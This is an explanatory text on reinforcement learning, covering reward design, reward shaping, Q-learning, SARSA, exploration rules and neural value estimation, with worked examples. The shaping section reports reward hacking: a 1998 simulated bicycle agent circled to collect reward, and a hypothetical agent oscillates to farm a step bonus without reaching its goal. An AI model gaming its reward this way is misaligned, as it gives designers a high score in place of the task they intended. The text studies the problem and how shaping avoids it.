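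An agent that maximises expected reward will choose an even chance of 11 or nothing over a certain 5. A designer who wants more caution might look for a new reward whose total is the square root of the original total. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible for discount factors of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical cases. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant.

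The right choice for a cautious agent depends on how much reward it already has. An agent might value its total reward by the square root, and have to choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. Starting from 0, the certain 5 is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble ½√11 ≈ 1.66, so the agent takes the 5. Starting from 100, the certain 5 is worth √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble ½√111 + ½√100 ≈ 10.27, so it gambles. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set each step's reward to the change in the total's square root. Otherwise the agent needs an algorithm designed for risk.

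Some goals are about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward depends only on what the agent does, and Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward expresses this kind of goal in every environment. In a familiar building, the designer could list every room with no way back and penalise the agent for entering one, but the list would be wrong in another building, or in the same one after somebody locked a door. A reward that worked in every environment would have to take the environment's transition probabilities as an input, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to estimate them.

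Strict priorities, such as safety before everything else, are a different kind of exception because they violate only one of the four utility axioms, continuity. A large penalty for disaster doesn't express a strict priority, because even with a penalty of 1,000, the agent will accept an extra 0.1% chance of disaster for any benefit above 1. Shakerinava and colleagues instead make each reward a list of numbers, which the agent compares in order, as it would Hausner's utilities. In one of their examples, the agent gives up a high reward on the right to take a safer route on the left, but it goes right from another state where both directions are equally safe.

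The equation for utility keeps the same form, but lists replace the single numbers and a matrix replaces the discount factor. As long as later steps count for less in each part of the list, some policy is still best from every starting state and never needs to choose at random. Problems with limits on averages may have no such policy. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that few practical goals rule out every trade-off, and that a single reward may still be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change.

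### Sparse rewards and hints

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer has to find it. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and co-authors as saying that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The designer also has to consider how the agent will learn. A reward can define the task and also leave what Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs" that help the agent find a solution.

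A sparse reward, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, is usually the easiest to get right, but an agent learns nothing from it until the first success. If success takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions, an agent that acts at random will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, and every failure will earn the same 0 no matter how many choices were correct. Dense rewards give feedback at intermediate steps. Developers also choose between sparse and dense rewards when they train language models on long chains of reasoning.

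However, a hint can easily change the task. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target three steps away, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step toward it. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight there is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 11 ≈ 12.8. If stepping back carries no penalty, the agent can also move back and forth forever and collect the bonus on every other step. That is worth 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … ≈ 50.3, so the agent does better by never reaching the target. With a discount factor of 0.9, going straight there is worth about 10.8 and moving back and forth about 5.3, so the agent goes to the target. A designer could therefore miss the mistake in one experiment and discover it in the next.

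Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). This is an early case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend.

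Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give hints that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When γ is 1, the extra reward is just the rise in potential. Around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, it adds up to

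[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the agent gains nothing from the loop, however long it is. In the example with the target, the potential could be minus the number of steps remaining. The agent then earns 1 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. If it starts three steps away, it earns a total of 3 for reaching the target, whether it goes straight there or wanders first.

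The same cancellation protects the best policy when γ is below 1. After three moves from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

If the task ends at s₃ and the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends, the term with the last state shrinks toward zero as the number of moves grows, leaving the same result. The hints therefore change the value of every policy from s₀ by −Φ(s₀). Since the agent can't affect where it starts, the hints don't change how the policies rank. When γ is 1, the argument works only if every policy eventually reaches the end.

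Ng and colleagues also proved that a hint of any other form can change which policy is best, and that a designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment and the original reward.

The guarantee covers what the agent should learn, but not how quickly. If the potential measures distance in a straight line and a wall is in the way, the hints may keep leading the agent into a dead end. Ng and colleagues tested their method on a grid where the agent received a reward of −1 per step and moved in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. The agent learned faster than without hints, even when they halved the potential.

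The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With the hints added, every state is worth exactly 0 under that policy, and any mistake immediately produces an expected loss, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. A designer who knew those values would have little left to teach the agent, but even a rough estimate can help.

### Measuring intelligence by reward

A reward defines success in one environment. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used rewards in 2007 to define intelligence in general, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure for a policy π is

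Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and that pays a total reward between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the total that the policy can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

For example, suppose one environment needs a program of 3 bits and another needs one of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other earns a weighted total of 0.1. An agent that scores 0.5 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other earns about 0.094, even though its unweighted average is 0.75 and the first agent's is 0.4. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of favouring simpler explanations. The weights also keep the sum over infinitely many environments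 finite.

No computer can calculate the measure exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest for an environment, it would have to rule out all the shorter programs, and some of those might run forever without giving an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Researchers can approximate the measure by testing an agent on a sample of short programs, but its main use is as a definition. The measure also has the same limits as the reward hypothesis, because it represents every goal by a single reward.

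### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the bolder claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this claim, which is about the abilities an agent would develop by maximising a reward, from Sutton's earlier hypothesis about whether a reward can express every goal.

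Silver and his co-authors give the example of a squirrel that maximises the food it eats. To do this well in a forest, it has to recognise nuts, control its body, remember where it buried its stores, plan for the winter and keep other squirrels from stealing them. The reward is simple, but the environment is complicated enough to make all these abilities useful. The researchers suggest that an artificial agent with a simple reward could acquire general intelligence in the same way, if it learned well enough from a rich environment.

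Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*, where "scalar" means a single number. They accept that maximising reward could produce intelligence, but argue that the reward should have several parts, much as animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and fear. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can also adapt quickly when their importance changes, whereas an agent trained on one weighted sum may have to learn again. They also worry about safety, because a single reward can encourage an agent to accept serious harm in exchange for large enough gains on another objective.

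Defenders of a single reward can answer that an agent with one reward can still track food, water and danger separately. An agent rewarded only for surviving would have good reason to do so, and could learn to give food or water more weight when it was scarce. Defenders can also cite Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which implies that a goal no single Markov reward can express must violate at least one of the five conditions. But that will not persuade someone who rejects the violated condition, as people who put safety strictly first reject continuity.

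The safety objection is strong as advice to designers but weaker as an argument against the claim about intelligence, because an agent with a badly chosen reward could still be highly intelligent. Its intelligence would make it more dangerous. The claim is hard to test because Silver and his co-authors did not specify a learning algorithm or how much experience it would need. If an agent failed to develop some ability, they could blame a weak algorithm, too little training or an environment that was too simple.

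## Learning what actions are worth by trial and repetition

Once the rewards are set, the agent has to learn which actions lead to a high return. A good action may bring no reward until many steps later, so the next reward is a poor guide. An agent that knew the value of every action in each state could choose the one with the highest value without looking ahead. As Sutton and Barto note in *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), almost all of the field's algorithms estimate the values of states or actions.

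### The Bellman equation

Every term of the discounted return after the first contains at least one factor of γ. Taking that factor out gives

G = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …) = R₁ + γG′,

where G′ is the return from the next state onward. Since a state's value is its expected return, it must equal the average next reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. For a policy π that chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), this becomes

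v(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)].

The first sum is over the possible actions, and the second is over the possible next states and rewards, with p giving their probabilities as before. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

For the middle-left move in the earlier noughts-and-crosses position, with γ = 0.9, the second sum is ½ × (−1) + ½ × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = −0.05, which matches the table. The 1 multiplied by 0.9 is the value of the state from which noughts is sure to win.

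The best possible policy takes the best action in every state, so its equation has a maximum in place of the average over actions:

v*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv*(s′)].

An agent that knows v* can act optimally by comparing its actions one step ahead, because the value of the next state already includes the reward expected after it.

### Calculating values from known rules

If the agent knows p, it can find v* without acting, by using value iteration. This method starts with a guess for every state, such as 0, and puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation to get a better value for each state. One pass through all the states is called a sweep, and the sweeps continue until the values stop changing.

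Sutton and Barto's example is a gambler who wants to reach $100 by betting on a coin that comes up heads 40% of the time. The gambler wins the amount staked on heads and loses it on tails. Reaching $100 earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and rewards are not discounted, so the value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal from that state. In a small version, all stakes are multiples of $25.

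| | $25 | $50 | $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After sweep 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After sweep 2 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| After sweep 3 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the second sweep, for example, a gambler with $75 stakes $25 and either wins or drops to $50, so the value of having $75 becomes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. These values can also be used to compare stakes for a gambler with $50. Staking all of it wins with probability 0.4, while staking $25 and playing perfectly afterwards wins with probability 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352. Staking everything is better because the odds are against the gambler on every toss, and it requires fewer tosses.

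Policy iteration is a similar method. It calculates the value of each state under a fixed policy, changes the policy to take whichever action looks best by those values in each state, and repeats. Each new policy is at least as good as the last. Sutton and Barto apply it to a car rental firm with two sites that hold up to 20 cars each, where the manager decides every night how many cars to move between them. Starting from a policy of never moving any cars, the method found the best policy after four improvements.

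Both methods require known rules and become impractical when there are too many states. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states, so a computer that updated a million per second would need about three million years to update them all once.

### Waiting for the outcome or learning on the way

A gambler who doesn't know how the coin is weighted can't calculate any of the values above, but can estimate them by playing. The simplest way is to wait until the end, see what the return was, and move the estimate for each state some of the way toward it:

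V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)].

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The step size α, also called the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. If α is 1/n on the nth visit to a state, the estimate equals the average of the returns so far. Methods that average complete returns are called Monte Carlo methods.

Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After a single step it uses the reward just received and the current estimate for the next state as a stand-in for the return:

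V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. By the Bellman equation, it averages zero when the estimates are correct.

Sutton and Barto compare the two methods using the example of a drive home from work. The driver predicts the time remaining at each stage, and the "reward" for each leg is the number of minutes it takes, without discounting.

| Stage | Minutes so far | Predicted minutes to go | Actual minutes to go | This leg plus the next prediction |
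|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | 43 | 5 + 35 = 40 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 5 | 35 | 38 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | 23 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Stuck behind a truck | 30 | 10 | 13 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Entering the home street | 40 | 3 | 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

Monte Carlo moves each prediction toward the fourth column, and temporal-difference learning moves it toward the fifth. With α = 0.5, the prediction at the car rises from 35 to 36.5 under Monte Carlo but falls to 32.5 under temporal-difference learning. The highway was fast and the delay came later, behind the truck, so temporal-difference learning assigns the delay to the road with the truck.

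If the estimates stay fixed during the run, a Monte Carlo error is the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors from that step onward. In the table, the temporal-difference errors of 10, −5, 5, 3 and 0 add up to 13, the gap between the first prediction and the actual time. Splitting the error up this way helps to assign credit. In the game in which MENACE lost three beads for a single blunder, a learner with accurate values for play against a good opponent would have had errors of 0 for the first two moves and −1 for the third.

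Temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimates during a run, also works in tasks that never end, and it makes better use of some data. Suppose an agent has seen eight runs. One started in state A, moved to state B with a reward of 0 and ended with another 0. The other seven started in B, and six of them ended with a reward of 1 and one with 0. If Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning both go over these runs repeatedly until their estimates settle, both give B a value of 6/8 = 0.75. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only run from A earned nothing. Temporal-difference learning gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B.

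The Monte Carlo estimate fits the past runs perfectly, but 0.75 is the better prediction if B is the same state however the agent reached it. If the description of B leaves out something that matters, and runs through A tend to go badly for that reason, the past results from A give the better prediction. Monte Carlo estimates also aren't affected by errors in the estimates for other states, which can be badly wrong early in training.

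In experiments, temporal-difference learning has usually learned faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks involving chance. Sutton and Barto compared the two on a random walk along five states, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the right-hand end and 0 for leaving at the left. The temporal-difference estimates were consistently closer to the true values, which run from 1/6 to 5/6. When they wrote, nobody had proved that either method is faster in general, and they remark that it isn't even clear how to state the question formally.

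### Q-learning

Good estimates of state values still don't tell an agent what to do if it doesn't know where its actions lead. In 1989 Christopher Watkins solved this in his doctoral thesis by estimating the values of actions directly. Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action in each state, and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

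Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, so it is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. If s′ ends the task, the maximum is 0. The step size α and the discount factor γ work as before. To choose an action, the agent only has to find the largest number in the row for its current state.

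Take a corridor with states S1, S2 and S3 and a goal at the end. The agent can move left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, start all the estimates at 0, and suppose the agent always moves right. These are its estimates for moving right:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
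| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 |
| After run 10 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Correct value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first run, the steps from S1 and S2 earn nothing and lead to states with estimates of 0, so no estimate changes until the agent reaches the goal. The estimate for S3 then rises halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. In the second run, the step from S2 leads to S3, which now has an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for S2 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The estimate for S1 stays at 0 until the third run, when it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.225 ≈ 0.101.

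The score therefore moves back one state per run. In a corridor of 100 states, the first state's estimate would stay at 0 until the hundredth run. Monte Carlo would be faster, since it would move the estimates for S1, S2 and S3 halfway to their correct values in the first run. An agent can also learn faster by remembering its steps. If it updates S3, S2 and S1 in that order after the first run, S1's estimate immediately reaches 0.101. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, point out that an agent can use remembered steps more than once, although this makes its estimates depend more on the particular rewards and transitions it saw.

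Always moving right also leaves every estimate for moving left at 0. The correct value of moving left from S3 is 0.81, because the agent can turn round and still reach the goal. The mistake is harmless in this corridor, but if there were a larger reward to the left of S1, the agent would never find it.

### The cost of exploration

Exploration is easiest to study in a task with only one state. Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.4 and the other does so with probability 0.6, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It tries each once, then always plays the one with the higher average payout.

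With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the worse machine pays on its first play and the better one doesn't. The better machine's average is then 0, while the worse machine's average can fall but never reaches 0, so the agent never goes back to the better machine. The agent can also get stuck on the worse machine if neither pays at first, which has a probability of 0.24. If the agent breaks ties at random, it stays permanently with whichever machine pays first. That is the worse one 40% of the time, which adds 0.096 to the 0.16.

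The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule. With a small probability ε, the agent chooses at random among all the actions, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate. The agent therefore keeps trying every action, and eventually corrects an estimate that started too low. But it also goes on choosing at random after it has learned all it needs. With ε = 0.1, it keeps playing the worse machine at least 5% of the time. The designer can lower ε over time, but then has to decide how quickly.

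Upper-confidence rules explore where the agent is least certain. On play number t, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c√(ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's average reward so far, N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried it, ln is the natural logarithm and c sets how much the agent explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the agent tries the action and grows slowly when it doesn't.

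For example, let c = 1 and suppose that after 100 plays the agent has tried the better machine 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and the worse machine 10 times, with an average of 0.4. The totals are 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 for the better machine and 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08 for the worse, so the agent tries the worse machine again. If it had played the better machine 60 times and the worse one 40 times, with the same averages, the totals would be 0.88 and 0.74, and it would play the better machine next.

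Each play of the worse machine yields 0.2 less on average than a play of the better one. The table gives the total expected loss compared with always playing the better machine. The figures for the upper-confidence rule are approximate and assume that the averages stay close to 0.4 and 0.6.

| Rule | 1,000 plays | 1,000,000 plays |
|---|---|---|
| Try each once, then the higher average | at least 32 | at least 32,000 |
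| ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 | at least 10 | about 10,000 |
| Upper confidence with c = 1 | about 17 | about 67 |

Sutton and Barto compared such rules on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each. An agent that never explored averaged a reward of about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55, and found the best action in only about a third of the problems. An agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action, but could never choose it more than 91% of the time. An upper-confidence rule with c = 2 generally did better than the ε = 0.1 agent, except in the first few steps. Starting all the estimates far too high also encourages exploration. Each action the agent tries then gives less reward than estimated, which lowers its estimate, so the agent switches to other actions even if it always takes the one with the highest estimate. This effect is limited to the start, so it doesn't help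 if the rewards change later.

With many states, exploration takes many more steps. In the corridor, all the estimates are equal until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then an ε-greedy agent with random tie-breaking picks every move at random. If moving left from S1 leaves the agent in place, it needs an average of 12 steps to get from S1 to the goal. With 100 states, it would need 10,100. An uncertainty bonus could send it toward states it hasn't visited, but Sutton and Barto warn that upper-confidence rules are hard to extend to tasks with very many states or with values that change as the agent learns.

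### When the estimates become correct

Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates in Q-learning converge to the correct values of the best policy, with probability 1, under these conditions:

1. The environment is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions, and the rewards stay within fixed limits.
2. The agent stores a separate estimate for each action in each state, as in a table.
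3. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely many times.
4. For each action in each state, the step sizes are between 0 and 1 and add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The paper's proof covers discount factors below 1. The paper also sketches an extension to tasks without discounting, provided the agent is certain to reach an end state eventually.

The fourth condition keeps the step sizes from shrinking too quickly or too slowly. Suppose an action always earns 1, its estimate starts at 0, and the step sizes are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. These add up to only 1, so the estimate gets stuck at about 0.71. A constant step size of 0.5 works in the corridor, where nothing is random, but not for a slot machine. The estimate would be at least 0.5 after every win and at most 0.5 after every loss, so it would never settle at 0.6. Step sizes of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on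 meet the condition, because their sum grows without limit while their squares add up to about 1.64.

Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state for one step the agent has taken. The cards are stacked in order with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial estimates. To take an action, a player goes down the stack to the first card that matches the current state and chosen action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability α, the learning rate for that step. On heads, the player receives the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate for that state and action, and the game ends.

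The Q-learning estimates are exactly the best values in this game. After two runs through the corridor, there are two cards for moving right from S3, each with a reward of 1. The player gets heads on one of them with probability ½ + ¼ = 0.75 and otherwise receives the initial 0, so the action is worth 0.75, as in the table above. As the stack grows, the card game's average rewards and next-state frequencies approach those of the real environment, so its best values approach the real ones too.

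The third condition is demanding, since no agent can try anything infinitely often, but Watkins and Dayan note that when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker condition. The agent can choose its actions in any way, as long as it keeps trying them all, and can even learn from a record of another agent's steps.

The theorem gives no useful bound on how long learning takes. Sutton and Barto say that step sizes that meet the fourth condition often make learning very slow, so researchers seldom use them in practice. When an agent knows the rules, each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, but Rawat notes that the guarantees for learning from samples are much weaker. In Rawat's simulations, exact calculation generally did at least as well as learning wherever it was feasible. The second condition matters too, because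 Watkins showed that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table, and neural networks don't use one.

### SARSA and the cliff

Q-learning updates each estimate as if the agent will take the best action from the next state onward. While the agent is still exploring, this isn't true. SARSA uses the action a′ that the agent actually chooses next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

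SARSA is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. It is called an on-policy method because it estimates the values of the policy the agent is following, including its random choices. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the values of the best policy, even when the agent is following a different one.

Sutton and Barto show the difference between Q-learning and SARSA on a grid where the start and the goal lie at opposite ends of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent uses the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. With Q-learning, the agent learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and sometimes falls off because of a random move. With SARSA, it learns a longer path away from the edge and receives more reward per run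 during training.

Suppose the agent is on a square at the edge, five steps from the goal. If it made no mistakes after its current move, the four actions would be worth −5 for going forward, −7 for stepping away from the cliff, −7 for going back and −113 for stepping off, which brings a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start, 13 steps from the goal. Q-learning always takes the maximum, −5, as the value of this square. With ε = 0.1, the agent goes forward with probability 0.925 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.025. Weighted by these probabilities, the four values average −7.8, and later random moves make the true value lower still. The agent has about a 22% chance of falling in ten steps along the edge, while walking one row further away adds only two steps to the route.

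The two methods estimate different things, so neither is wrong. If the designer plans to switch exploration off after training, the path along the edge is the right one to learn. If random slips will continue, or if falls during training are damaging, the safer path is better. The two methods eventually agree if ε gradually falls to 0. But because SARSA's estimates depend on the agent's exploration, a proof that they converge needs more detailed assumptions about how the agent explores than a proof for Q-learning does, as Singh and colleagues explain. For example, setting ε to 1/t at step t works, provided the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

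SARSA's updates are also noisier, because they depend on which action the agent happens to choose next. Expected SARSA removes this noise by using the average value over the policy's choices, such as the −7.8 above. It needs slightly more calculation per step, but on the cliff it did better than SARSA over a wide range of step sizes.

### Why the maximum overrates actions

The maximum in Q-learning can also make the agent overestimate the value of its best action, a problem separate from exploration. If the agent has played each of the two slot machines once, the higher of the two averages is 1 unless both machines failed to pay, so it is 1 with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. On average, the agent would estimate the value of its best action at 0.76, although the better machine is worth only 0.6. Each average is correct in expectation, but taking the maximum favours whichever machine was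 lucky.

The overestimate grows with the number of actions. If ten machines each pay 1 half the time, the highest average after one play each is almost certain to be 1, twice the true value. In a task with many states, Q-learning then passes the inflated estimate back to earlier states, as it passed the goal's reward back along the corridor.

Sutton and Barto give an example in which noisy estimates lead to bad choices. From the starting state, going right ends the run with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, each of which ends the run with a random reward that averages −0.1. Going left is therefore worse on average, but because the estimates are noisy, one of the many actions usually looks good. Early in training, an agent using Q-learning went left much more often than right. Its ε-greedy exploration, with ε = 0.1, accounts for going left only 5% of the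 time, but even after long training with a constant step size, the agent still went left about 10% of the time.

Double Q-learning answers the problem by keeping two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and tossing a coin at each step to decide which one to update. If the coin selects Q₁, the update is

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α[r + γQ₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)],

where a* is the action with the highest estimate in Q₁ for the next state. One table chooses the action and the other estimates what it is worth. If an action looks good in Q₁ only because of a few lucky rewards, Q₂ has learned from different steps and is unlikely to share the error. In Sutton and Barto's example, the agent then learned to go right with almost no sign of the bias.

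The second table doubles the memory needed, and each table learns from only half of the steps. The estimates can also be too low. Suppose the agent plays each slot machine once for each table and breaks ties at random. Using Q₁, it then picks the better machine with probability 0.6, so the average estimate from Q₂ is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, although the better machine is worth 0.6. This error shrinks as the agent uses Q₁ to pick the better machine more often.

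## Estimating values with a neural network

A Q-learning table for Go would be too large to store, because the game has about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions by John Tromp's exact count of 2016. Even with unlimited memory, the table would be little help after the opening. Almost every position from then on is new to the agent, so that position's entry would still hold the initial guess. The agent has to estimate the values of new positions from what it learned in similar ones.

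Function approximation replaces the table with a formula v(s, w), where w stands for a set of adjustable numbers called weights. There are far fewer weights than states, so each update changes the estimates for many states at once:

w ← w + α[target − v(s, w)] ∇v(s, w).

In temporal-difference learning, the target is still r + γv(s′, w). The gradient ∇v shows how fast the estimate rises with each weight, so each update makes the largest changes to the weights that affect the estimate most.

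Suppose a checkers program adds 0.1 to a position's value for each extra piece and 0.2 for each extra king. It values a position with two extra pieces and one extra king at 0.4, but the target is 0.9. With α = 0.1, the weight for pieces rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2, to 0.2, and the weight for kings rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, to 0.25. The program now values the position at 0.65. Its value for a position with three extra pieces and no extra kings also rises, from 0.3 to 0.6, even if it has never seen that position. This improves the estimate if extra pieces matter as much there and makes the estimate worse if they don't.

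A person chose what to count in this example, but a neural network can learn what to count. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The outputs of each layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the estimate.

### Checkers and backgammon

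In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM published an account of a checkers program that learned this way. It scored positions with a weighted sum of features that Samuel had chosen, and it looked a few moves ahead. After each move, it adjusted the weights to bring a position's score closer to the score it found by looking ahead from a later position. This method became known as temporal-difference learning decades later.

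Fairly good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable". Sutton and Barto point out that it received no reward for winning; Samuel relied instead on a large fixed weight for having more pieces than the opponent. During long sessions of self-play the program sometimes got worse, and Samuel had to set its largest weight to zero before it improved again. Sutton and Barto suspect that its scores had become consistent with one another but had little to do with who won.

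Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used a neural network and a real reward in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s. The network had 198 inputs that described the board and whose turn it was, a layer of hidden units, and an output that estimated the chance of winning. For each roll of the dice, the program tried every legal way to play it, typically about 20, and chose the one that led to the position with the highest estimate. It played both sides and updated the network's weights after every move. The weights started random, so the first games took hundreds or thousands of moves.

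Sutton and Barto's textbook lists how successive versions did:

| Version | Hidden units | Self-play games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 40 | 300,000 | level with the best other programs |
| 1.0 | 80 | 300,000 | lost to experts by 13 points over 51 games |
| 2.1 | 80 | 1,500,000 | lost to an expert by 1 point over 40 games |
| 3.0 | 80 | 1,500,000 | beat an expert by 6 points over 20 games |

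Version 0.0 is the most impressive example of learning, because it was given only the rules and the raw position. Later versions also had inputs designed by Tesauro, a backgammon expert, and from version 2.0 they searched further ahead, so the extra self-play explains only part of the improvement. The matches were short for a game with so much luck, so a margin of a few points is weak evidence of who was stronger.

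The success was hard to repeat in other games. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that until 2013 most people in the field thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful for games, and that many master's theses had confirmed this.

### How estimates can grow without limit

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning converges under certain conditions when its estimates are stored in a table. With function approximation, the estimates can instead grow without bound. The risk comes from combining function approximation with off-policy data and bootstrapping, which means updating an estimate toward a target that contains another estimate. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad and show the problem in an example with only two states.

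Let the estimated values of the two states be w and 2w, so that they share a single weight. A step from the first state leads to the second with no reward. The agent updates only the first state, perhaps because its data contain no steps out of the second. The gradient is 1, so each update is

w ← w + α[0 + γ × 2w − w] = w[1 + α(2γ − 1)].

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value, although the agent has never received a reward. Each update raises the first estimate toward the second, but it raises the second by twice as much, so the gap widens. If γ were below 0.5, w would shrink.

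Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. If the agent stores the two values in a table, the second never changes and the first settles at 0.9 times the second. If it doesn't bootstrap and uses the actual return of 0 as the target, each update multiplies w by 0.9. If the data are on-policy, they also include the step out of the second state. If that step ends the run with no reward, its update multiplies w by 1 − 4α = 0.6, so the two updates together multiply w by about 0.65.

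TD-Gammon bootstrapped and used a network, but it learned from the positions that its own play reached. That probably helped, as did the dice, which forced it to explore. In 1997 John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning converges on such on-policy data when the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, but they gave an example where it diverges with a more complicated function.

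### The deep Q-network

Q-learning is off-policy and bootstraps, so adding a neural network completes the triad. A team at DeepMind nevertheless made the combination work on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The first version, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), learned to play seven games from the raw pixels. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested a fuller version, using one design across 49 games.

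The input to the deep Q-network, or DQN, is four recent frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame would show where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The first three layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters all over the image, so the network can recognise an object wherever it appears. Two fully connected layers then produce one estimated value for each available action.

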